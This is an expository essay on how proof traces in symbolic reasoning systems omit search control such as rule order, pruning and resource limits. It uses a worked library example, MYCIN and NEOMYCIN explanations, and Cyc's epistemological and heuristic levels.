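# Search control missing from symbolic proof traces: heuristics, pruning and resource limits in Cyc and other reasoning systems

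## What a proof trace records and what search leaves out

A symbolic reasoning system is a computer program that draws conclusions from a knowledge base of facts and rules that people have written in a formal language. Since each conclusion comes from particular facts and rules, the program can print the chain of steps that supports an answer, usually called a "proof trace" or "justification". A program with many rules must also choose which rule to try next, which lines of reasoning to drop and when to give up. Whatever determines these choices is called control knowledge, and a proof trace usually omits it. How much this omission matters depends on whether control can change the answer.

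Cyc, which the company Cycorp has built over four decades, holds tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Doug Lenat, who led the project, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make a strong claim for its traces. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), they write that Cyc produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of the reasoning behind each argument for or against an answer, including the provenance of every fact and rule used. They contrast Cyc with large language models, whose output may be plausible without being correct.

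Lenat and Marcus work through the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program starts with a description of the situation, six common-sense rules (such as "people love their children") and the negation of the statement to be proved. It combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the negation was false. Lenat and Marcus offer the whole chain of deductions as the answer to "Why?". The eight starting statements make 28 possible pairs, and every new conclusion adds more. Combining most of these pairs would not help the proof, and the example does not show how the program picks the useful ones.

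In a system of Cyc's size, most of the work is choosing which inferences to make. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in the knowledge base could yield tens of billions of new conclusions, yet Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds. Their paper discusses control separately from the ability to explain a conclusion. Of its sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI, the first is that the system can recount its line of reasoning, and the twelfth is that it can reflect on its own tactics and change them.

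### Backward chaining on six rules

Backward chaining, a common way to answer a question from facts and rules, works back from the question to the facts. To prove a statement, called the goal, the program finds a rule whose conclusion matches it and replaces the goal with the rule's conditions, which become new goals, or subgoals. A goal that matches a stored fact needs no further work. When no goals remain, the program has a proof.

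*Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes selecting a subgoal to work on during a proof search from choosing a rule to apply to it. If selecting one subgoal leads to no proof, the program need not try selecting the others, because every subgoal has to succeed. But if one rule leads to no proof, the program may need to try others, because a different rule may give one. Poole and Mackworth (2010) call the selection of a subgoal "don't-care" nondeterminism and the choice of a rule "don't-know" nondeterminism. The possible choices of rule form a search tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each rule that might apply at that point. A branch fails when one of its goals matches neither a fact nor a rule.

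Suppose a library keeps these six rules about its archive:

- R1. A person may enter the archive if that person is a curator.
- R2. A person may enter the archive if that person holds a pass and the archive is open.
- R3. A person may enter the archive if a curator escorts that person.
- R4. A person holds a pass if that person is a visiting scholar.
- R5. A person holds a pass if that person is on the staff.
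- R6. A person is on the staff if that person has a signed contract.

It also has three facts: Mara has a signed contract (F1), the archive is open (F2), and a curator escorts Mara (F3). The query is whether Mara may enter the archive. The program tries the rules in list order, works through each rule's conditions from left to right, and stops at the first proof.

It begins with R1 and needs to show that Mara is a curator. No fact or rule supports that, so the branch fails. It goes back and tries R2, which gives two subgoals: Mara holds a pass, and the archive is open. For the pass it tries R4 and looks for evidence that Mara is a visiting scholar. There is none, and a second branch fails. R5 replaces the pass with the subgoal that Mara is on the staff, R6 replaces that with the signed contract, and F1 supplies the contract. F2 disposes of the other subgoal. The program answers "yes" and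 prints:

1. Mara has a signed contract (F1).
2. Mara is on the staff (from 1, by R6).
3. Mara holds a pass (from 2, by R5).
4. The archive is open (F2).
5. Mara may enter the archive (from 3 and 4, by R2).

This is a proof in three steps, one for each rule it applies, and it is complete as a proof. As a record of the search it lacks the following:

- the failed attempts with R1 and R4;
- the fact that the program never tried R3, which would have succeeded at once through F3;
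- the order of the rules, which is the only reason why R2 came before R3;
- the decision to look into the pass before checking whether the archive was open;
- the instruction to stop at the first proof;
- any limit on time or depth, or the absence of one.

None of this is carelessness on the part of whoever wrote the printing routine. In the notation of Poole and Mackworth, the program starts from the clause "yes ← *enter*" and rewrites its right-hand side until nothing is left:

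yes ← *enter*
yes ← *pass* ∧ *open* (by R2)
yes ← *staff* ∧ *open* (by R5)
yes ← *contract* ∧ *open* (by R6)
yes ← *open* (by F1)
yes ← (by F2)

A derivation can be defined as a sequence of lines in which each line follows from the previous one by a clause in the knowledge base and the last line has an empty right-hand side. A failed branch never reaches an empty right-hand side, so it cannot be part of a derivation under this definition.

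The steps in a trace may not be the steps the program took. *WhyNot* (Chalupsky and Russ, 2002) describes three ways a system can obtain the proof it displays. The inference engine can build the proof while answering the query, it can rerun the query in an explanation mode, or a separate procedure can construct a proof without regard to how the engine reached the answer. All three can yield a valid proof, but only a proof built during the original run is sure to come from the search that produced the answer.

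### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between what a system knows and how it searches is nearly as old as the field. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part represents the world in a form where the solutions to problems follow from the represented facts. The heuristic part uses this information to solve the problem and decide what to do. In a later lecture, McCarthy assigned the rules for drawing legitimate conclusions to the epistemological part and the problems of search to the heuristic part. Under this division, a proof trace contains only epistemological material.

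To isolate the epistemological part, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". An experimenter presents it with proof steps, and it checks whether they are correct but does not look for proofs itself. The trace for Mara would pass this check, and the program would not need anything on the list of omissions. Their full "reasoning program" must also be able to find the proof.

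McCarthy and Hayes (1969) also had a term for what is missing. They called a representation heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning processes that the system actually goes through in solving a problem. They proposed the idea tentatively and did little more with it. Cyc later adopted the division in its own architecture, with one level for expressing knowledge and another for efficient inference, but the term's meaning changed. Yuret (1997), in *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*, explains heuristic adequacy as the ability to infer common conclusions efficiently. A system can be adequate in this sense while its traces reveal nothing about its search. The 1969 sense is closer to what a reader of traces would want, and Cyc may be able to meet it. According to Lenat and Marcus, its language allows statements about what the inference engine is trying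 to do at any moment, and why, though a justification does not necessarily include them.

"Algorithm = Logic + Control" (Kowalski, 1979) divides an algorithm into a logic component, which is the knowledge used to solve a problem, and a control component, which is the strategy for using that knowledge. Kowalski credited Hayes with the underlying idea that computation is controlled deduction. According to Kowalski, changing the control affects only the algorithm's efficiency, not its meaning. He is right if the meaning of a set of rules is what logically follows from them. But control can also affect what a program returns, because a program can stop before it has found everything that follows. A trace without control can therefore lack more than information about running time.

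### Four questions and a test

A reader may use a trace to find out whether the conclusion follows, why the system gave this answer and not another, why it took this route, or what would have changed the answer. People often use the word "why" to ask any of these four questions.

A trace is most useful for checking whether the conclusion follows. Anyone can take the five lines about Mara, look up each rule and check each step. The conclusion may still be false, because a rule may be wrong or may hold only by default, meaning that it allows exceptions. Lenat and Marcus make the same reservation about the smiling parent. The logic is sound, but people love their children in the vast majority of cases rather than all of them, so the result is only a strong argument.

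It is harder to explain why the program returned one answer and not another. Suppose the library adds the fact that Tomas is a curator and asks for one person who may enter. With the rules in their listed order, the program returns Tomas, through R1. With R3 at the top, it returns Mara. Either trace would be valid, and neither would mention the other person. When a query fails, there is no trace. Chalupsky and Russ point out that standard explanation methods need a proof, and after a failure the system has only a large number of failed attempts. The cause may be a missing fact, an error in the knowledge base, a badly posed question, or a limit on depth or time. A system can detect and report some of these, such as a timeout, but others make the query fail silently.

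Search control, almost by definition, determines the route to a proof. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, another section of the textbook, describes a "how" command, with which the user asks for the rule behind a conclusion and then for the rule behind each of its conditions, down to the facts. When the system asks the user a question, a "why" command traces upwards from that question to the goal that prompted it. Together the commands let the user explore the whole proof, but they don't show why the system tried a rule before the alternatives. The textbook lists as an advantage of "how" that the user doesn't need to know about the proof procedure or the actual computation. It also says that the same mechanism can explain how the system found a result, which seems too generous, because the mechanism shows how the result can be proved but leaves out the two failures that occurred during the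 search.

A trace can mislead readers about what would have changed the answer. Mara would be admitted even without her contract, although a reader of the five lines will naturally assume that she needed it. With F1 deleted, the program tries R1 and R2 without success, then admits her under R3 because a curator escorts her. The trace gives a sufficient reason for the answer but does not show whether that reason was necessary.

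Chalupsky and Russ built WhyNot to diagnose failed queries by constructing partial proofs and pointing to the gaps in them. They used it on a version of the Cyc knowledge base with over a million facts and 35,000 rules. In their small demonstration, the system cannot tell whether a man named Fred speaks German. WhyNot suggests that the answer would be "yes" if Fred's parent Phil had been born in Germany (a plausibility score of 0.708), or if Fred were a German citizen (0.556). The version they describe concentrates on missing facts, but a query that failed because of a time limit might not need any new facts.

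To find out whether control made the difference, one has to keep the facts and rules fixed, vary the control, and see whether the answer changes. Control that alters the answer under this test is answer-changing control. The library example, with its original three facts, gives these results:

| Control | Rules the program tries | Answer | Proof in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed order, no limit | R1, R2, R4, R5, R6 | Yes | Three steps, from the contract |
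| R3 first, no limit | R3 | Yes | One step, from the escort |
| Listed order, at most four rule attempts | R1, R2, R4, R5 | Not proved | None |
| R3 first, at most four rule attempts | R3 | Yes | One step, from the escort |
| Listed order, no branch more than two rules deep | R1, R2, R4, R5, R3 | Yes | One step, from the escort |

Without a limit, the order of the rules changes the trace but not the answer. With a resource limit, a bound at which the search stops, the answer can change too. If the program may make only four attempts, whether it answers "yes" or "not proved" depends on the order. The depth limit in the last row causes pruning, which means that the program drops a branch without fully exploring it. The program abandons the route through the contract one rule short of success and then finds the escort. Its trace is the same as if it had tried R3 first and dropped nothing.

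When a yes-or-no question has a finite search tree and rules as simple as these, a program that searches the whole tree if necessary will find a proof whenever one exists. The order of search can therefore affect only how much computation the search takes and which proof it finds. Search control can change the answer only if the system also has something else, such as a limit that ends the search early, a rule that treats failure to prove a statement as evidence against it, or a procedure for choosing among conflicting arguments.

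A single changed answer shows that a form of control can change answers, but an unchanged answer shows only that it did not do so for that query and those facts. The depth limit in the last row leaves the answer unchanged because F3 is in the knowledge base. Without F3, the same limit would turn a "yes" into "not proved".

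## Rule order in MYCIN and the attempt to state strategy explicitly

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and their treatment. It was one of the first programs that could answer questions about its own reasoning. Like the library program, it used backward chaining, but it asked the user for facts about the patient and tried every rule that could bear on a goal instead of stopping at the first proof. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, and MYCIN combined the evidence from all the rules that applied.

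### Reading back the rules

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a RULE command that displayed the LISP code for the rule under consideration. The group saw that an English version would give a physician a partial justification for the program's question. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to reach higher goals, and added HOW. Both worked much like the textbook's commands of the same names.

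Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about J. Smith, a patient with meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain). MYCIN's question 23 was whether J. Smith was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times before answering. Each time MYCIN printed the goal it was pursuing and the rule that linked this goal to the one below:

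- Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) as the cause.

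MYCIN marked the first three conditions of Rule 543 as established, so only the fourth, about steroids, remained in doubt. The user answered NO. MYCIN concluded from Rules 343 and 395 that J. Smith had not received corticosteroids, and Rule 543 failed on that condition. When the user later asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids, it printed the failed condition. In reply to two further questions, it cited Rule 395 and then question 23.

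MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of the search. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a "history tree" with a node for each goal. Each node lists the rules MYCIN tried for that goal, whether each one succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The tree therefore included the failed attempts that the library trace lacks, but it did not record why MYCIN tried one rule before another.

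The explanation routines also depended on what their programmers knew about the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that ran the rules. Scott and colleagues wrote a set of "specialists", each able to answer one type of question, and built the relevant knowledge of how the interpreter worked into each one, rather than trying to have the program read the interpreter's code. This was a sensible way to save work, but if someone had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, MYCIN could have described a procedure that it no longer followed.

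The WHY command had one fixed meaning, and MYCIN answered it by looking up the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal that rule would help to settle. Davis, who wrote the facility, acknowledged that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense. It could not explain why a rule was true or why the consultation was following a particular plan.

### What the rule format concealed

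Clancey ran into these limits with GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the theory that rules from human experts would make sense to learners. Students have to learn how to conduct a diagnosis as well as which findings support which conclusions. In an analysis first published in 1983, Clancey searched the rule base for the diagnostic plan and found parts of it in places where MYCIN could not explain them.

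The order of MYCIN's rules contained no plan. When MYCIN needed to know whether a case of meningitis was bacterial, it collected all the rules about kinds of meningitis, not just those about the bacterial kind, and tried them in numeric order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would therefore raise alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). Clancey (1981) calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary" in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the analysis.

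In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, a crowded home, alcoholism, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student looking for the reasoning behind this sequence would find none below the level of the overall diagnostic goals. Often one question came before another only because of how the rules were numbered. MYCIN tried all the relevant rules anyway, so a different order should have produced the same evidence, leaving aside the effect of its numeric certainty threshold, and would mainly have changed the conversation.

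The order of conditions within a rule was a different matter, because the rule authors had chosen it. Rule 092, the "goal rule" at the top of every consultation, has these conditions:

1. Gather information about the patient's cultures and current therapy.
2. Determine whether the organisms growing on the cultures require therapy.
3. Consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms that the therapy should cover.

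MYCIN then recommends a therapy. The rule is written as a logical statement, in which the order of the conditions should not matter, but Clancey observes that it is really a procedure. Order also matters in the diagnostic rules. Rules 535 and 543 both start by requiring that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available and that the infection is bacterial. These conditions set the context in which each rule applies, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it determines what kind.

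Clancey recovered the whole plan by listing MYCIN's goals in the order the program finished them. MYCIN establishes whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, bacteremia or cystitis, then which cultures are contaminated, which show significant growth, and which organism they contain. For meningitis without a positive culture, it then determines whether the disease is bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover. Both sequences run from the general to the specific, a strategy known as top-down refinement. A user who typed WHY would see the conditions in the right order, but with no indication that the order was significant.

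Some conditions spare the user a question. Rule 535 reads, in full: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient's age is greater than 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The age condition, which Clancey calls a screening clause, reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics, rather than any connection between age and the bacteria. Because it comes before the condition about alcohol, MYCIN never asks whether a small child is an alcoholic.

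The trace lists the age condition among the reasons for the conclusion, so a reader who takes it at face value will think that being over 17 is part of the medical evidence. The condition can also change the result. If an alcoholic patient is 16, the rule fails, and MYCIN loses the evidence for *Diplococcus* that the drinking would have supplied. Strictly, the condition changes what the rule says and is not a form of control that can be varied while the rules stay fixed. But the rule writers added it to control the questioning, and the rule format gave them no other place for it. Clancey recommends stating relations like the one between age and alcoholism separately, and says that some, including this one, should carry a certainty factor because they are not true by definition.

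Rules 343 and 395 seem to serve a similar purpose in the steroids dialogue. Both replace several narrow questions with one broad one, so answering NO when asked whether the patient is a compromised host also rules out steroids. A user who answers NO without thinking of the patient's medication will not get a second chance to mention it.

Rule 086 depends on control in a stronger sense. It applies when an organism's aerobicity (whether it can grow in oxygen) is unknown and the culture is more than two days old. It then concludes that there is evidence that the organism is an obligate aerobe (0.5) or facultative (0.5), because these types may take a long time to grow. Aerobicity appears in both the conditions and the conclusion, and Clancey calls such rules self-referencing. MYCIN tried them only after running all the ordinary rules for the goal and setting their tentative conclusion aside.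 "Unknown" in Rule 086 therefore means that no ordinary rule reached a conclusion.

Another MYCIN rule can be used to test whether control changes the answer. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, Rule 027 gave a certainty of 0.8 that an organism was facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen, and 0.2 that it was anaerobic. Suppose that the culture in such a case is three days old. In MYCIN's normal order, Rule 027 comes first, so the aerobicity is no longer unknown and Rule 086 does not fire. If MYCIN tried Rule 086 first, the rule would fire and add obligate aerobe as a possibility with a certainty of 0.5. The answer would differ even though the facts and rules were the same. Anyone reading the printed text of Rule 086 can see that the aerobicity must be unknown, but not that the interpreter has to delay the rule for this condition to work as intended.

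Other self-referencing rules fill in the most probable value when nothing else is available. For example, an unstained coccus is treated as gram-positive. Others rule out tuberculosis when there is evidence for both tuberculosis and a fungal infection, and the evidence for the fungus includes hard data. The order in which these rules are evaluated is part of the medical judgement.

### Strategy, structure and support

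Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which can be illustrated with Rule 543, the steroids rule. Strategic knowledge is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Here, the plan is to look for factors that would broaden the list of possible diagnoses. Structural knowledge organises the medical facts so that a plan can refer to them. It includes the facts that steroids are among the factors that compromise a host, that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, and that bacterial meningitis has both common and unusual causes. Support knowledge justifies the rule. In this case, steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.

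MYCIN represented very little of this. Its knowledge base did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It also lacked the support for its rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and discolours the teeth. A physician who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when the infection threatens the child's life, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

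To see whether this knowledge would improve explanations, Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For Rule 535, it printed that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic patient is a compromised host. The program first had to remove the clauses that set the context or screened out questions. This left only one condition in the vast majority of rules. Most of what MYCIN displayed as the grounds for such a conclusion determined when the rule would run.

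Support knowledge makes a rule easier to believe, but it does not describe what the program did, because MYCIN reached its conclusions without it. Clancey found that physicians, too, often could not justify the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. He gives the example of medical students who learn that bacteria "eat glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited this explanation, but it still worked as a memory aid.

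### Meta-rules

Strategic knowledge concerns search, and MYCIN could already hold some of it in meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. Davis's *Meta-Rules* treated the problem as reasoning about control. The interpreter consulted the meta-rules for a goal just before it tried the ordinary rules, and used them to order the ordinary rules or drop some of them.

Meta-Rule 002 applies when the infection is a pelvic abscess. If some rules mention Enterobacteriaceae in their conditions and others mention gram-positive rods, there is suggestive evidence (0.4) that MYCIN should try the rules about Enterobacteriaceae first. The meta-rule fixes the order of the rules at every subgoal below the one it belongs to, which produces a line of reasoning and changes the order of MYCIN's questions.

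Meta-rules improve on numeric order because they state the preference in a form the system can print, so a user can find out why one group of rules came first. If a meta-rule only reorders rules, the exhaustive search should still collect the same evidence. But if it drops rules, the search loses any evidence they would have supplied, so the meta-rule belongs in the explanation of the answer as much as any medical rule does.

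Clancey objected that Meta-Rule 002 gives an order without stating the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. The rule also omits the medical fact that makes the principle apply here, that Enterobacteriaceae are more likely than gram-positive rods to cause pelvic infections. An infection with different common causes would need another meta-rule, and a long list of such rules would apply the principle many times without stating it. A student could learn the strategy from examples, but the program could not explain it.

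The objection comes from a teacher, and its importance depends on what the user wants. A user debugging a MYCIN run would find exactly what determined the order in Meta-Rule 002, and the principle would add nothing to that account. Judging whether the order was sensible also requires the principle and the medical fact.

Other programs of the period had the same problem, but worse. MOLGEN, which planned experiments in molecular genetics, followed a "least commitment" strategy of first finding the differences, then sketching an abstract plan, and only then refining it. Its designer encoded this strategy as numerical priorities on the planning operators. As Clancey notes, an explanation system for MOLGEN could therefore report only that one task had a higher priority than another.

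### NEOMYCIN's tasks

Clancey's own remedy was to rebuild the program. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a medical consultation system that reorganises and extends MYCIN's knowledge and states the diagnostic strategy separately, in a form that is not specific to medicine. Untangling the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) explains how NEOMYCIN produces its answers. NEOMYCIN's strategy consists of 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. A task is a diagnostic goal, such as testing a hypothesis. Each task has an ordered set of metarules, each with a condition and an action. The condition checks the medical knowledge or the history of the consultation, for example for a finding that has not yet been followed up. The action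 may start another task, apply a medical rule or put a question to the user. One metarule reads, in effect, "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the causes labelled unusual in its medical knowledge, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and listeria, and considers each in turn.

NEOMYCIN keeps an audit trail. Whenever it starts a task, it records the task's focus (such as the hypothesis under test) and the metarule that called for the task. When a metarule succeeds, the program records the questions asked as a result and the answers. To explain its behavior, it fills in a general English template for the task or metarule from this record.

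The patient in the sample consultation is Mary, aged 42, who has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to characterise the data just obtained and develop the differential (the list of possible diagnoses), and that severity is a characterising feature of headaches. A second WHY brings up a higher-level task, which is to give thorough consideration to any recent findings. Another command, ABSTRACT, repeats the first explanation without mentioning Mary or her headache.

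NEOMYCIN uses the same strategy in different circumstances. It asks about fever because it is testing for infection, and fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it asks about granulomas on a biopsy because it is testing for tuberculosis, which a history of granulomas makes more likely. Both questions come from the same task, through different metarules. When it asks whether the patient has been in hospital recently, its stated purpose is to "round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into past medical history". The HOW command lists what the program has done for a task, what it is doing now and what it will do next.

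MYCIN would have answered any of these questions with the medical rule that needed the information. NEOMYCIN prints the reason for the step within the diagnosis. That reason did lead to the step, because the metarules direct the consultation and the explanation comes from the record of the run. Similar sentences could have been attached to MYCIN's rules, but for a question whose place in the sequence depended on rule numbers, they would have been an after-the-fact explanation based on a plan that MYCIN did not have.

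NEOMYCIN tries the metarules of a task in a fixed order, but its explanations do not give the reasons for that order. Hasling and colleagues list this as future work, along with explaining why a metarule failed and what justifies the metarules. Clancey says the order was arbitrary for one group of metarules, which choose what evidence to ask for, because he had no theoretical basis for ranking them. In other places the order carried an unstated strategy, such as considering sibling hypotheses before more specific ones. The problem Clancey found in MYCIN's rules therefore reappeared among the metarules, although there were far fewer of them.

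The lack of information about failed metarules may matter more in NEOMYCIN than it would have in MYCIN. MYCIN tried everything relevant, whereas NEOMYCIN's strategy selects which hypotheses to pursue, so the program may never consider a hypothesis that no metarule brings up. A user who wonders why it did not consider a certain disease would need to know which metarules did not apply, and why.

Hasling and colleagues also found that making only part of the strategy explicit left gaps in the explanations. When a LISP function or a chain of medical rules made a decision, the program had no explicit strategy to cite. They therefore rewrote two low-level functions, for acquiring new data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. This made the explanations more accurate, but they could now include the fact that the program had asked a question because its rules had failed to supply the answer.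 Hasling and colleagues considered this detail, though true, uninformative for most users, and preferred to skip to a higher task. Even a system that keeps a complete record of control must therefore leave some of it out to produce a readable explanation.

Few commercial systems followed. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, found that many expert system shells (ready-made programs to which customers add rules) offered only minor variations on MYCIN's HOW and WHY. Strategic explanations need extra knowledge about the order of tasks, and the shells gave customers no place to enter it. Southwick had tried a simpler method, in which a system divides its knowledge into topics and announces when it starts and finishes each one. For example, a user answering questions about benefits learns that the system is trying to show that John is unemployed, and later that it has succeeded. These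 announcements make the questions easier to follow but do not explain why the topics come in that order.

### What users gained

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey does not establish which type of explanation they would have found most useful.

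Southwick illustrates the main types of explanation with a program that attributes a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter. The trace explanation is that the engine spluttered and that spluttering may mean a faulty filter. The strategic explanation is that the program checked the fuel system first, out of three engine subsystems, because the symptoms suggested a fault there. The deep explanation, which supplies what Clancey calls support, is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

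Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared trace, justification and strategy explanations in a laboratory. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert auditing system that provided all three types. Ye and Johnson examined how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions, and found that explanations can make the advice more acceptable to users and that justification was the most effective type for changing attitudes towards the system.

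This result is only weak evidence against the effort that went into NEOMYCIN, because the experiment had just twenty auditors and measured whether they came to accept a conclusion. A good reason to believe a rule is likely to help with that more than an account of which subsystem the program checked first. NEOMYCIN's explanations were meant to show students how to carry out a diagnosis themselves, so a test of them would have to measure whether students diagnose better afterwards. Hasling and colleagues mention their own trials only briefly. These showed that users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy, so beginners may benefit little.

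Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, a user who becomes more confident is unlikely to find out if that confidence was misplaced. Southwick proposes a stricter standard, that an explanation should enable the user to act on the conclusion or refute it. By that standard, a persuasive justification of Rule 535 could do harm if it led a physician to overlook the age condition, which kept the rule from applying to a 16-year-old drinker.

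## How Cyc divides its display language from its reasoning modules

Clancey moved MYCIN's strategy out of its medical rules and stated it separately. Cyc's developers divided their system differently, mainly to make reasoning faster. People read and write Cyc's knowledge, and read its reasoning traces, in a single logical language, the epistemological level (EL). The program stores the same knowledge in many other forms and reasons with specialised code, which together make up the heuristic level (HL).

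### Why Cyc needed two levels

Cyc began in 1984 as a frame system. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots for its properties. Cyc's inference engine ran if-then rules over these records. A slot can hold the name of Anna's mother, but frames are poorly suited to statements about everyone. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences look alike, but all Swedes have the same king, not the same mother. Logic expresses the difference with quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists").

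When frames could not express something, the developers used raw Lisp code instead. Such code can produce an answer, but it contains no statement that the rest of the program can reason with or print. *Cyc: A Midterm Report* (Guha and Lenat, 1990) introduced a translator to solve this problem. People would write in general logic, and the translator would turn their statements into forms that special-purpose mechanisms could handle quickly.

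Two accounts of the original mistake differ but are compatible, because the final design has one language for people and many representations for the machine. Yuret says the team used two languages, frames for efficiency and predicate calculus for expressive power, because it did not appreciate the EL/HL distinction from the start. Lenat and Marcus say the mistake was assuming there would be only one representation. That representation would have had to be higher-order logic, and the team would have kept looking for a fast general algorithm that probably does not exist.

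Most other symbolic systems gain speed by restricting the language. A knowledge graph, for instance, stores only relations between two things. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* gives the rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure of the fluid upstream. This rule would be awkward to store in a knowledge graph, but in CycL, the language of the EL, it is a single assertion with seven arguments.

The name "heuristic level" can mislead because McCarthy and Hayes used "heuristic" only for problem solving, while Cyc's HL also includes the stored knowledge and the code that draws conclusions from it. A trace written only in EL can therefore omit some of the inference as well as the control. Cycorp's *Heuristic level* suggests a more accurate name, "implementation level".

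### One query through the engine

Cycorp's *Transformation* uses a rule that Homer Simpson likes as a friend anyone who willingly eats doughnuts. Suppose the knowledge base also states that Bob is a firefighter and that he willingly eats doughnuts, and that its hierarchy of concepts leads from firefighter up to animal. A user asks whether Bob is an animal whom Homer likes as a friend:

(and (isa Bob Animal) (likesAsFriend HomerSimpson Bob))

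Each of the two inner expressions is a literal, a single relation with its arguments. The user also chooses a context and sets inference parameters to encourage or discourage particular methods and to limit the resources the engine may use.

The engine first puts the query into a standard form. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, a component called the canonicalizer converts EL sentences to HL and turns logically equivalent sentences into the same HL sentence. This cannot be true of every equivalent pair, since no algorithm can decide equivalence in full first-order logic, but it is plausible for simple changes such as swapping the two literals. The order the user wrote them in should then not affect the search. Cyc's engine has to choose an order itself, whereas in MYCIN the order of a rule's conditions carried part of the diagnostic plan.

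The canonicalizer also rewrites the query as one or more alternatives, each consisting of literals joined by "and". The example already has this form, with one alternative. Another component, the decanonicalizer, translates HL expressions back into equivalent EL ones, so a sentence on the screen may differ from both the one someone typed and the one the engine used.

The next stage takes place in the inference harness, which consists of the Worker, the Tactician and the Strategist. The Worker stores the query as a "problem", an object that also records its links to other problems and the units of work that the engine has done or could do on it.

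Removal solves a literal outright, either by proving it or by finding values for its variables. In the example, a removal module for the concept hierarchy solves the literal "Bob is an animal" by following the links from firefighter to animal. Removal always makes the problem simpler.

Transformation uses a rule to replace a literal with others. No stored fact says that Homer likes Bob, so the engine applies the doughnut rule and now has to show that Bob willingly eats doughnuts. The library program made the same move when it replaced a goal with a rule's conditions. The new problem may be no easier than the old one, but here another removal module finds the stored fact about Bob, and the Worker passes the proof back up to the original query. What remains to be proved at each point is:

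*isa Bob Animal* ∧ *likesAsFriend HomerSimpson Bob*
*likesAsFriend HomerSimpson Bob* (after removal, using the hierarchy)
*eatsWillingly Bob Doughnut* (after transformation, using the rule)
nothing (after removal, using the stored fact)

The inference parameters can change the answer. If they forbid transformation, the engine cannot use the doughnut rule and fails to prove that Homer likes Bob, although the facts and rules are the same. The outcome also depends on each assertion's direction setting. Cyc uses a "backward" rule only when answering a query, but it can apply a "forward" rule as soon as the rule's conditions become true. If the doughnut rule were forward, Cyc could have concluded that Homer likes Bob when someone entered the fact about the doughnuts. A removal module could then find the stored conclusion even with transformation forbidden.

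Cyc also has pragmatic requirements, or "pragmas", which are assertions about a rule that state what must be true before the engine may use that rule. In MYCIN, such conditions had to be listed with the medical evidence inside the rule, as the age limit in the alcoholism rule was. A pragma could hold that age limit outside the rule. The age limit could still block the rule, but a reader would be less likely to mistake it for a medical cause.

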